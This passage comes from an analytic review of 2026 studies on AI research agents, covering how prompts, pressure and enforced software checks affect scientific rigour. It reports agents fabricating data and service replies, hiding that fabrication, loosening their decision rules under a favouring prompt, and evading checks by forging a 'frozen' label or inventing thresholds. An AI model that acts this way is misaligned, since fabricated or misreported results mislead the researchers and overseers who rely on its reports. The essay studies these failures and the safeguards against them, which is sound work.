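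The largest study in this area, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), suggests that instructions matter little. The researchers ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight areas, including identifying molecules from their spectra and working out which metals are in a solution. They paired three language models with two *scaffolds*, the programs that format a model's prompts, run its tools and return the results. The model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the scaffold for 1.5%. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds alone can't repair agents' reasoning and that developers will have to train models differently. If they are right, adding rules to a prompt will usually do little good.

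### Evidence that agents collected and never used

To study how the agents reasoned, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of logs as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments and so on, and mark which steps drew on which. In 68% of the logs, the agent collected evidence that it never used, and in 53% it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. It revised a hypothesis because of contrary evidence in only 26%.

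One agent was trying to identify a molecule. According to a simulation, its candidate should produce a certain signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured signal came from three. The agent wrote that this ruled the candidate out, then submitted it anyway and blamed the mismatch on the simulation.

The 68% figure is the share of logs in which at least one result went unused, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. The labelling instructions treated every tool response as evidence, which would include the response to a routine step such as copying a file. Agents that do more have more chances to leave a result unused, which may explain why the figure was 81% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most successful of the three models, and only 35% for the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

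Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model, revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence in 41% of logs, compared with 21% for GPT-4o and 13% for GPT-OSS-120B. These rates come from a table in the paper's appendix, but the appendix text gives only 4% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o, so the exact numbers are doubtful.

### Starting an agent partway through a successful run

The team also tested whether better context could rescue an agent, using a method that they call trace intervention:

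1. They ran each task 15 times and saved the logs of successful and failed runs.
2. They cut a log short, keeping either the first one or two steps or everything except the last one or two.
3. They put the shortened log into a new agent's history and reran its tool calls, so that files and measurements matched.
4. The new agent carried on from there, with no sign that it had not taken the earlier steps itself.

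Giving agents one or two steps from a successful run was enough to raise their success rate on a routine machine learning task. On the tasks that required them to identify molecules or metals, or to plan a chemical synthesis, the success rate rose only when they received a nearly complete solution.

Ríos-García and colleagues call this an extreme form of scaffolding and argue that if even this doesn't fix the reasoning, prompts won't either. But a log records what one agent did on one problem. It doesn't contain a general rule, such as "list the rival structures and test each one", and the team point out that they supplied actions, not instructions. They also report the results of this test as success rates, which don't measure whether the agents started using their evidence.

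When agents were given most of the log of a failed run on the two identification tasks, their success rate fell to 12% or less. An agent that has gone wrong seldom recovers by itself, which supports MAIA's practice of asking a copy of the model that has not seen the earlier experiments.

### What the 1.5% measures

Neither scaffold contained rules for rigour. In one, called ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and its tool calls as a single text. In the other, it calls tools through a structured interface. All the agents had the same system prompt. A factor's share of the variance depends on how much the researchers varied it. Suppose that each scaffold moves the log-odds of success by $g$ from the average, one up and one down. The scaffold then contributes

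$$\frac{(+g)^2 + (-g)^2}{2} = g^2$$

to the variance. With two similar scaffolds $g$ is bound to be small, whatever a third and very different scaffold might do.

The 1.5% also concerns whether agents completed their tasks, not whether they reasoned well. The analysis of unused evidence covered only ReAct logs, so it can't compare scaffolds. But when experts annotated other logs by hand, they marked 240 planning statements by Sonnet 4.5 under ReAct and 34 under the other scaffold.

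One part of the study tested something closer to an advisory rule. The team wrote descriptions of each tool at three levels of detail, and the longer ones included advice on method, such as using a database search to check a proposed molecule. The extra advice changed average scores by no more than 0.05 in any area. This is evidence that advice on method can have almost no effect on success, though a model may give advice in a tool description less weight than a direct instruction.

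The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024 and Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. GPT-OSS-120B produced malformed output in 41% of its logs, which would hide the benefit of almost any instruction.

### A protocol for hypotheses and beliefs

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, got different results with a scaffold built for rigour, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent must register every hypothesis with the probability that it is true, and can change that probability only by attaching evidence. It can call a hypothesis supported if the probability is 0.8 or above and refuted if it is 0.2 or below, and the software rejects any verdict that doesn't match these thresholds.

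The agents had to explain which crystal structures a fixed machine learning model of atomic forces favors for a family of compounds. On one such question, Takahara and Mizoguchi compared an agent using the protocol with an ordinary planning agent, running each three times with GPT-5.5. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating a belief. With the protocol, new evidence led directly to an updated belief 78% of the time, and the agent sometimes revised a hypothesis and tested the new version. In one case, it lowered the probability of an explanation based on the atoms' electrons from 0.50 to 0.14. It then lowered the probability of a refined version from 0.58 to 0.18 and moved on to other explanations.

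Part of the contrast comes from how the steps were counted. Attaching evidence with the protocol's tool counted as a belief update whenever the probability changed. The planning agent had no such tool, so an update would have counted only if the agent had written it in prose. Takahara and Mizoguchi also didn't compare the accuracy of the two agents' explanations.

The protocol's thresholds ensure that a verdict matches the agent's stated belief, but that belief may not fit the data, because the agent chooses the probabilities and certifies its own evidence. Every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended up supported. The paper acknowledges that the agent may not have tested these hypotheses hard enough.

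Stronger models used the protocol more fully. GPT-5.5 registered an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run and resolved all of them. GPT-5.4-mini registered 6.7 and left 36% open. GPT-4.1 registered 4.0, and in one run it never attached its computed results to any hypothesis. Takahara and Mizoguchi agree with Ríos-García and colleagues that a protocol is no substitute for a capable model. But their results, like HYVE's, suggest that a purpose-built scaffold can change which steps an agent takes, though in both cases software enforced part of the procedure.

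### The same estimates and the opposite verdict

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varied only the wording of the prompt. Two coding agents, Claude Code running Opus 4.7 and Codex running GPT-5.5, tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They used survey data that 73 human teams had already analysed, few of which had found support for the hypothesis. Each agent did the whole study 20 times with a neutral prompt and 20 times with a prompt that asked it to favour results in line with the hypothesis.

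| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, favouring | Codex, neutral | Codex, favouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates significantly in line with the hypothesis | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Runs that declared the hypothesis supported | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Plans with an explicit decision rule | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Claude Code changed its methods, for instance by making less use of a standard technique for removing fixed differences between countries and years. Its estimates hardly changed, but it drew different conclusions from them, and the share of its verdicts that were supportive rose from 10% to 90%.

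A *decision rule* states in advance what results would count as support, such as negative and significant effects on at least four of six survey questions. Claude Code often wrote such a rule into its plan without being asked. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in verdicts mainly to agents leaving the rule out when the prompt favoured the hypothesis. Their own numbers suggest that this is at most a small part of the explanation. Only three fewer plans had a rule, while 16 more runs declared support. Even if all 12 runs without a rule declared support, at least

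$$18 - 12 = 6$$

of the eight runs *with* a rule must have done so too. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule did.

Claude Code seems to have dropped its rules between the plan and the conclusion. Ten of its conclusions quoted a rule from the plan under the neutral prompt, but only two did under the favouring prompt. In a few runs, it openly loosened its standard. In one of these, it adopted a new rule after seeing that 16 of its 18 main estimates, significant or not, pointed in the hoped-for direction. Codex wrote no decision rules under the neutral prompt, yet its verdicts barely changed between prompts. Writing down a rule was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for resisting the prompt.

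This has the same weakness as a preregistered plan that nobody compares with the paper. It also shows why a trial of procedural rules has to measure analysis and reporting separately, since Claude Code's estimates alone would have made the prompt look harmless.

The experiment covers one research question, and only one of the two agents showed the effect. It also measures obedience, since the agents had been asked to favour the hypothesis. It doesn't measure how often Claude Code would overclaim when nobody wants a particular answer, although the two supportive verdicts out of 20 suggest that it would not do so often.

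### Beliefs, hints and requests

Telling the agents that they believed in the hypothesis, without asking them to favour it, had much less effect. Claude Code's supportive verdicts rose from two to five out of 20, and Codex's rose from three to four. Both changes could easily be due to chance.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found a similar pattern in nearly 5,000 runs with four models. Their agents analysed three datasets, including one used to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The prompts ranged from describing the hypothesis as implausible to encouraging the agent to search for an analysis that supported it. The share of runs that declared support was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most encouraging prompt than with the most sceptical one, depending on the dataset. Prompts that only described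 the hypothesis as plausible made a comparatively modest difference.

This experiment included two safeguards that resemble procedural rules. Bertran and colleagues fixed in advance the quantity that all agents had to estimate, and an AI auditor then read each full log and rejected invalid analyses. The auditor rejected 23% of the runs with a neutral prompt and 57% of those with the strongest encouragement to search. The prompt still shifted the conclusions of the runs that passed, because there were enough defensible ways to estimate the quantity that an agent could find a favourable one without making an obvious mistake.

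Bertran's team also cite work by Asher and colleagues, who found that language models can adapt analytical conclusions to a researcher's apparent preferences.

Better models may not solve this. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) gave 14 models simulated data on the effects of hospital mergers, so they knew the right answer. The models that were most accurate with neutral wording often changed their conclusions most when the prompt hinted at a desired result. This complicates the finding that stronger models make fuller use of a protocol. A model that responds to more of its prompt may follow a good rule more closely but also respond to a hint it should ignore.

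### Pressure to finish

A prompt that insists on a finished report can encourage overclaiming even if it doesn't favour any particular conclusion. In Yang, Liu and Xu (2026), *SciIntegrity-Bench*, seven models attempted 33 research tasks with built-in traps, many of which no agent could honestly complete as requested. The work was seriously flawed or amounted to misconduct in 34.2% of the 231 runs, with outright misconduct in 15.6% of all runs.

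Agents did worst when a task set an explicit constraint that they couldn't meet, such as using a particular online service without an access key. Of the 21 runs on such tasks, 20 had a problem. Qwen3.5 invented the service's reply, including an identification number, and wrote its report as if the reply were real. The agent put delivering the report ahead of following a clear written instruction.

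Agents had problems in 11 of 21 runs on tasks where they could easily mistake a correlation for a cause. In one task, a retailer had set each month's advertising budget as a share of its previous sales, so sales and advertising would rise together even if the advertising did nothing. Gemini 3.1 Pro noted this problem in a code comment, but then ran a regression that didn't solve it and reported a return on advertising of about 1,099%. A rule telling the agent to check for confounding would have added little, because it had already noticed the problem.

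Yang and colleagues then used three tasks with missing or far too little data to test the effect of pressure. The standard prompt forbade the agent to stop, ask for clarification or report failure. They compared it with a version without those instructions, running every model on every task three times under each prompt (63 runs per prompt). Removing the instructions reduced the number of runs in which the agent fabricated data without disclosing it from 13 (20.6%) to two (3.2%). The number of runs that the paper lists as completed with synthetic data barely changed, from 36 to 35. Yang and colleagues conclude that pressure affects whether agents admit to inventing data, but not whether they invent it.

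That conclusion depends on how one reads the counts. In the first round under pressure, the two counts add up to 17 of 21, the same as the number of problem runs on these tasks in the main results. This suggests that the counts cover separate categories, disclosed and undisclosed invention. If so, the total number of runs with invented data fell from 49 to 37, and removing the pressure prevented some of the invention as well as much of the concealment. Either way, most runs still contained invented data after the pressure was removed.

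Disclosing limitations was also less useful than it sounds, because agents often described a limitation in a separate section and left the findings, tables and recommendations unchanged. A disclosure checklist could produce reports like this.

The labels in this study come from its authors, who did not measure how well they agreed with each other. The experiment on pressure only removed a harmful instruction. Nobody tested whether adding an instruction to stop when data are missing would have reduced fabrication further.

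### The right evidence and the wrong cause

In the experiments on verdicts and pressure, agents could often have avoided the error by reporting what they had found. But sometimes an agent has the evidence and can't work out what it implies. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) studied this with simulated organisms. Each had 20 genes, three external signals and three traits that the agent could measure. A hidden fault had left one gene stuck at high or low activity, or one signal permanently on. The agent could raise, lower or block any gene and switch on signals. It then had to name the fault and propose a treatment to return the traits to normal.

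Treatment was much easier than diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them. Sonnet 4.6 also restored all 20 and correctly diagnosed 35%. A treatment can work by compensating for the fault elsewhere in the network, just as steering with F can make a model write Portuguese even if the model doesn't normally use F to do so.

Gogleva and colleagues could simulate every possible experiment under every possible fault, so they knew what each agent could have learned. In 53 of the 60 organisms in the full study, the available experiments were enough to identify the fault. Among organisms with at least one rival explanation that an experiment could rule out, 91% of sessions included such an experiment before the diagnosis, but agents got only 30% of those diagnoses right. Ruling out one rival may leave others, so not all of the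 remaining 70% were failures to use decisive evidence, though some clearly were. One agent got three results that counted against gene G008, ran another 14 experiments, and then named G008 as the cause, although the agent's treatment still worked.

Doing more experiments didn't help. Sessions with more experiments than a model's median had a diagnosis rate of 26%, against 29% for the rest.

To find the step that failed, the team gave all seven models logs of real sessions with varying amounts of help.

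| What the model received | Correct answers, range across models |
|---|---|
| The log, two possible faults and the result that each fault predicts for every experiment | 88–100% |
| The log and the two possible faults | 51–74% |
| The log alone | 37–77% |

The models could find the decisive result in a long log and interpret it if someone told them what each explanation predicted. Their accuracy fell when they had to work out the predictions themselves. When two faults predicted practically the same outcome, the models correctly called the result uninformative only 30–53% of the time. Otherwise, they usually picked whichever prediction was numerically closer.

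An obvious rule would be to write down what each rival explanation predicts before running an experiment. HYVE's workflow already has the agent state the result it expects under its own hypothesis. But the models are bad at working out what an explanation predicts, so an agent might follow the rule, write down the wrong predictions and reach a wrong conclusion that is better documented. The rule would be more promising if the agent also had a tool for calculating the predictions, but such a tool is rarely available for a language model's internals.

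Another possible rule is to test every suspected component in both directions. When agents had pushed the faulty gene or signal in both directions, they diagnosed it correctly 71% of the time, compared with 4% when they had pushed it in only one. For F, the rule would mean both steering with it and ablating it. Gogleva and colleagues caution that agents may test a component more thoroughly because they already suspect it. A trial could settle this by giving the rule to a random half of the agents.

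### When a rule competes with other instructions

None of these experiments added a written rule for rigour while holding everything else fixed, so they are only indirect evidence about advisory rules. They most clearly suggest that instructions change what agents report more easily than the evidence behind it. A different prompt reversed Claude Code's verdicts, but its estimates stayed about the same. Removing the pressure to finish nearly eliminated undisclosed fabrication, though most runs still invented data. An advisory rule will probably also affect how an agent words and qualifies its claims more than what it knows.

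The effect will also depend on the rest of the prompt. An agent may read "do not claim more than your experiments support" alongside "identify the role of every component" and "continue until the report is complete". If it never established a component's role, it can't follow all three. The experiments on unmeetable constraints suggest that agents often put delivering a finished product ahead of limiting their claims. HYVE creates this kind of conflict by requiring exactly one label per component.

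Before adding any rules, developers can remove some of these conflicts by deleting instructions that forbid stopping and by accepting "role not established" as a finished answer. They could also require the conclusion to repeat the plan's decision rule beside the result, since Claude Code omitted its rules there. These changes are easy to make and could plausibly help, but nobody in these studies tested them.

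A good test would cross the rule with the pressure that it is meant to resist. Let $u$ be the share of unsupported claims in each of four groups of agents:

| | Neutral prompt | Prompt that demands a finished explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | $u_{00}$ | $u_{01}$ |
| Advisory rule | $u_{10}$ | $u_{11}$ |

The rule's benefit is $u_{00} - u_{10}$ with a neutral prompt and $u_{01} - u_{11}$ under pressure. A trial that used only neutral prompts would measure the first benefit and could give a badly wrong estimate of the second, which matters more when someone is waiting for an answer. Detecting a gap between the two benefits takes about four times as many claims as detecting a single benefit of the same size. A gap of 10 percentage points would require roughly 3,100 independent claims, which agents can produce much more easily than human authors can.

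## Experiments with checks that can block a claim

An agent can ignore advice to ablate F before describing its role, but it can't bypass a program that rejects any report that lacks the ablation. The outcome then depends mainly on what the program checks for. In 2026 several teams built such checks into research agents, and some measured the effect of removing a check. Their agents worked on subjects from software engineering to seismology, not on the internals of neural networks, but the checks would work in much the same way in interpretability research.

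### From a research question to an admitted claim

Xia and Wang (2026), in *RESEARCHLOOP*, describe a system that keeps an agent's claims in a ledger outside its conversation. A claim about the Portuguese feature F would pass through it like this:

1. *Question.* A person fixes the overall research question, which the agent can't change. A file lists the smaller questions under it, such as "Does F affect which language the model writes?"
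2. *Claim.* The ledger records the candidate claim and the kind of evidence it needs. An empirical claim needs more than a description of how a tool works.
3. *Task.* The agent receives a contract that lists the question, the files it may change, the files it must produce and the claims it may not make. The software rejects any task without a question attached.
4. *Evidence.* The agent runs the experiment, and the software adds the results to a store that allows additions but no deletions. If a run fails or a file is missing, the software records this as a blocker.
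5. *Gate.* A program compares the stored files with a list of requirements that a person wrote.
6. *Admission.* If everything on the list is there, the claim becomes "admitted" and the paper may assert it. Otherwise it stays in the ledger as "blocked" or "contradicted".

Xia and Wang keep the ledger outside the conversation because an agent that can edit both a claim and the record of its evidence could change the record to suit the claim. The "blocked" status gives the agent an honest way to finish, which HYVE's format lacked.

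The gate can check that a file exists, that it has certain contents or that nobody has altered it. Xia and Wang print the gate for their own claim that ResearchLoop reduces unsupported claims. It checks only that a record of controlled runs, a locked list of baselines and an audit file exist, so the claim would pass even if the audit showed that ResearchLoop had increased unsupported claims.

### ResearchLoop's controlled study

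The study used 16 tasks from software engineering research, such as finding the cause of a slowdown or reconciling experiments with conflicting results. Each task came with a folder of logs, settings and benchmark results, and the agent had to write an analysis. Xia and Wang compared the full ResearchLoop system with an ad hoc prompt, a prompt that set out a sequence of steps, and three reduced versions of the system. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, did every task three times under each condition.

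The percentages below are calculated from the published differences.

| Condition | Unsupported claims | Difference from the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Full ResearchLoop | 4.9% | |
| Ad hoc prompt | 13.3% | +8.43 points |
| Step-by-step prompt | 13.4% | +8.47 points |
| Without the evidence gate | 10.3% | +5.41 points |
| Without the list of research questions | 8.3% | +3.39 points |
| Without the audit step | 10.7% | +5.82 points |

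The full system cut the rate by 63.3% compared with the ad hoc prompt. But with only 16 tasks, neither comparison with a prompt was statistically significant (p = 0.08 and 0.09). Xia and Wang give no significance tests for the removals.

They also list an earlier 225-run test in which the gate had no effect, and they call it a properly powered negative result. They later corrected the scoring script, which had been counting introductory phrases as unsupported claims, especially in reports written without the gate. That correction should have made the gate look less useful, so it doesn't explain why the gate made a difference in the later study.

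A bigger problem is that the script treats a claim as supported if the sentence refers to a file, table, metric or computation in the folder. "F controls which language the model writes (steering_log.csv)" would count as supported even if the log showed no effect. A true claim such as "F is more active on Portuguese than on English" would count as unsupported if it had no reference. The score therefore measures whether a claim has an evidence trace, and an agent can improve it by adding file names. Xia and Wang acknowledge that a claim with a complete trace can still be scientifically weak.

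The full system also made fewer claims than the baselines. Xia and Wang describe this as a quality filter, but they didn't count how many sound claims it removed, so some of the improvement could come from suppressing claims. They also don't make clear whether software enforced the gate during these runs or the prompt only told the agent to apply it, which would mean the study tested advice rather than a check that can block a claim.

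In a smaller experiment, a coding agent wrote programs for 50 steps of scientific problems. Its programs passed the benchmark's own tests on 7 steps with ordinary prompting and 24 with ResearchLoop's protocol. Because those tests checked whether the programs worked, the improvement is harder to dismiss as a change in wording. It suggests that the protocol can improve the work itself, although there was only one run per condition and the result doesn't show which part of the protocol helped.

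### What the checks rejected

*OmniScientist* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) gives a much more detailed record of what enforced checks catch. The system it describes receives a dataset, generates a research question, runs analyses and writes a paper. When the agent tries to finish a stage, a Python function inspects its output and the record of what it ran. If the function finds a problem, it returns the reason and the agent continues working. The stage ends only when the output passes or the agent runs out of steps.

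The team ran the system on 36 real datasets with Claude Sonnet 5. The checks on ideas and experiments rejected 115 attempts to finish, and only four runs passed both without a rejection.

| Reason for the rejection | Number |
|---|---|
| A non-significant analysis was left among the findings | 51 |
| The main finding was missing, in the wrong place or badly labelled | 9 |
| A required field was empty | 49 |
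| Anything else | 6 |

In Li and colleagues' table, 60 of the 115 rejections (52%) concerned the selection of results. They write that the share was two thirds, but that is right only for the experiment stage (60 of 87). Still, in 26 of the 36 runs the agent tried to keep at least one non-significant analysis in the paper.

The remedy can cause the selective reporting that the check is meant to prevent. Unless such an analysis is the main finding, the agent has to move it from the paper to the log. Across the 36 runs, 67 of 332 analyses were moved this way. The agent must still include them when it corrects for multiple tests, which protects the remaining results from p-hacking, but readers of the paper never see them. For example, if steering with F had a significant effect and ablating F had none, the ablation would go into the log, even though it is the result that suggests the model may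 not rely on F.

One of the checks comes close to addressing correlational overreach. It requires the agent's proposal to state what the data can't establish and to separate what the agent will measure from any causal or mechanistic interpretation. This check rejected three attempts, each time because the agent had left the required field empty, so it apparently tests only whether the agent wrote something. An agent could pass it by using the same sentence in every proposal.

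### Removing the check on numbers

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu et al., 2026) tested what happens to finished papers without a check on their numbers. The system saves every value from its experiments in a registry that the writing agent can read but not change. Once the agent has drafted a paper, a program extracts each number and looks for it in the registry under the same experimental condition. If a number in the abstract or results has no match, the program rejects the paper. It replaces unmatched numbers in other sections with a visible placeholder.

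The team ran the system on ten machine learning topics with and without this check. It made three attempts at each topic and kept the one with the highest score. A paper counted as acceptable if it scored at least 5 out of 10 for quality. Three papers were acceptable with the check and five without it, but the team inspected those five by hand and found that three contained values that weren't in any measurement record.

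That leaves two acceptable papers with genuine numbers, compared with three when the check was on. The sample is far too small to show that the check has no downside, but there is no sign that it suppressed good papers. Judged by scores alone, the check would have appeared harmful. Keeping the best of three attempts may have exaggerated the problem, because an attempt with invented results could easily outscore one with real results.

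The check has an obvious weakness, which is that it accepts real measurements even when they are uninformative. In one run, the agent compared eight ways of estimating how well a model will perform on new data. A fault in the experiment gave all eight a bias of exactly zero. The zeros were real measurements, so they passed, although they couldn't show which method was better. The system's coding prompt includes an instruction to run a pilot and check that the conditions give different scores, but the paper still passed. A program could easily enforce that rule if someone anticipated this failure.

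### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

A more common problem for checks on numbers is a real value that belongs to something else. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined 256 numbers from 18 papers that AI agents had written for a benchmark of open research problems. After excluding settings and extraction errors, they had 211 results and traced 158 of them to the right source in the agent's files. Of the remaining 53, only six were missing from the files, and the other 47 were real values that belonged to something else. Adjusted for how the team had sampled the numbers, such values made up 81% of the unsupported ones.

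One agent reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but the value came from the baseline. Other papers presented a standard deviation as an error, or one run's result as the average of three. In one case, the number in the files that matched the reported value was the time a step had taken.

A check that only looks for a number somewhere in the files accepts 87–95% of unsupported numbers. OmniScientist checks its experiments in roughly this way, by testing whether a number appears in the output of a real run. The check rejected one number in 36 runs, and Li and colleagues conclude that outright fabrication is rare. They may be right, but the check would have missed most of the errors that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found. AutoResearchClaw's registry is stricter because it keeps the experimental conditions apart, but it stores both averages and standard deviations, so an agent that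 confused the two might still get a match.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. To guard against coincidence, it repeats the search with slightly different values and certifies the real value only if it fits better than all of them. The team compared this checker with a language model given the most likely matches from the files. The test used 129 results, 94 traceable and 35 not.

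| Check | Traceable numbers accepted, of 94 | Unsupported numbers accepted, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| The value appears somewhere | 94 | 33 |
| Language model | 91 | 11 |
| Checker | 51 | 6 |
| Checker and language model both accept | 51 | 1 |

Requiring both to agree removes nearly all the unsupported numbers and almost half of the sound ones. The real loss would be greater, because the sample contained a larger share of certified numbers than ordinary papers do, where the checker certifies only about a third of the traceable numbers. Using it as a gate would therefore suppress many sound claims, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend sending uncertified numbers to a person instead of treating them as false.

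Preventing the mistake would be better. An agent that inserts values directly from labelled result files has fewer chances to attach them to the wrong experiment than one that retypes them. But a correctly attributed number can still come from a badly designed experiment.

### Frozen plans and separate judges

A check on the finished report comes too late to stop an agent from choosing its standard of success after seeing the results. *Research-Native by Construction* (IdeaHorizon Team, 2026) describes a system called AFS that is meant to prevent this.

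A planning agent writes down the questions and what would count as an answer to each, such as a threshold or an observation. The software freezes the plan. An experiment can't start without a frozen plan, and the software compares the experiment's settings with the plan before it runs. The agent can amend the plan, but it has to give a reason, and the old version stays on record.

The agent that runs the experiment reports whether the data are credible and the run was honest. Only the planning agent can declare the hypothesis supported or refuted. A reviewing agent later reads the logs and audits the manuscript. This division of roles stops the experimenter from grading its own work, but the planner still decides whether its own plan succeeded. The planner may be as biased toward a positive answer as the experimenter, so a stricter system would give the verdict to a third agent.

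The team's examples show how agents get around checks. When the software refused to freeze one document, the agent saved it again with the label "frozen". In a history project with nothing to measure, a check required a numerical threshold, so the agent invented one in which a gap of 30 years weakened the hypothesis and a gap of 20 years refuted it. The software now rejects forged labels and requires either a source for each threshold or a qualitative criterion instead. A plan for F could also contain an arbitrary threshold. If it says the error must rise at least twice as much on Portuguese as on Spanish, a reviewer should ask why the threshold is two.

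*Research-Native by Construction* reports no benchmark and no comparison with agents that lack these rules. It describes two completed projects as illustrations, and in one of them the system refuted its own preregistered hypothesis. The main figures come from internal logs of an earlier version that inspected each run afterwards and could terminate it. In 76 of 87 cases where a check failed, it never passed again, and the paper-writing agent completed none of its 17 runs. The team stopped using the checks to end runs and now passes the checks' findings to the reviewing agent.

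Checks that block worked much better in OmniScientist, where 35 of 36 experiment stages eventually passed. The systems did different work, so the difference could have many causes. One likely cause is that OmniScientist's agents learned what was wrong while they could still fix it.

### A judge with fixed rules

Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *FactReview*, provide the nearest thing to a comparison between instructions alone and instructions with rules in code, although their system reviews finished papers and doesn't write them. For each claim, FactReview searches the literature, checks derivations and sometimes runs the paper's code. A run counts as evidence only if it matches the claim in three ways:

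$$(d_o, m_o, \theta_o) = (d_c, m_c, \theta_c)$$

where $d$ is the dataset, $m$ is the metric, $\theta$ is the model, and the subscripts stand for the run's output and the claim. This rule deals directly with real numbers from the wrong experiment. A language model then judges whether the evidence is sufficient and which side it favours, and a program turns those judgments into a final status.

The team compared FactReview with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on 300 papers, using the same underlying model, verification instructions and budget for both. FactReview labelled 6.8% of flawed or questionable claims as supported, less than half of Codex's 15.3%. It recognised slightly fewer of the sound claims (77.6% against 81.7%). This is a far better tradeoff than the checker for numbers offers.

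The fixed rules may not fully explain FactReview's performance, because it also divides the work among specialised agents. The human annotators who supplied the right answers started from claims that FactReview had extracted, which could also favour it.

Whether a paper passes a gate that relies on a language model also depends on which model is used. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second model grade 30 of the benchmark's papers for integrity with the same criteria, it passed 12, while the official judge had passed six. The software around the two models also differed, so the models may not account for the whole gap.

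### What code can verify about F

Suppose an agent wants to report that steering with F makes the model write Portuguese. A developer could split the requirements like this:

| Requirement | What code can verify | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A steering run exists | The log shows F's direction added at a stated strength | Whether the model would ever reach that strength normally |
| A random control was included | The same prompts also ran with a random direction of equal size | Whether a random direction was the right control |
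| The effect is on language | A language detector labelled more of the outputs as Portuguese | Whether outputs with broken sentences should count |
| The number belongs to the claim | The feature, prompts, metric and model match the log entry | Whether the metric measures what the sentence is about |
| The report names rival explanations | The field isn't empty, and the languages it names appear in the logs | Whether the agent missed an obvious rival |
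| The wording fits the method | The verb is on the list for steering experiments | Whether the recommendations imply more than the verb does |

A program can confirm that the random control ran on the same prompts and that F had the larger effect. But a random control is easy to beat, as it was for Yavuz's near-constant neurons. A feature for Romance languages in general might also beat it, and so might one that makes the model mention Lisbon, if the detector is poorly designed. Someone has to know that the agent should also compare F with features for related languages.

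A reviewer can make this judgement before the experiment, as in a registered report, for example by adding the strongest Spanish feature to the plan as a control. Choosing the control takes expertise, but once it is in the frozen plan, a program can check that the agent ran the control at the same strength and reported the result, whatever it was. This would also prevent the problem with OmniScientist's rule, because the agent would have to keep an ablation with no effect in the report.

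The program needs logs that the agent can't edit. If ResearchLoop's gate checks for a "manifest.json" file, an agent with access to the folder can create one. For F, the server that holds the model should itself record each intervention, including the feature, strength, prompts and outputs. The program could then reject a report with no steering run, a number from the wrong run, or outputs that were identical in every condition.

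A person or a separate model would still have to judge whether the results justify the sentence. That judge needs the code and logs as well as the report, since MechEvalAgent agreed with experts far less often when it could see only the report. The judge should also be able to send the agent back to run another experiment.
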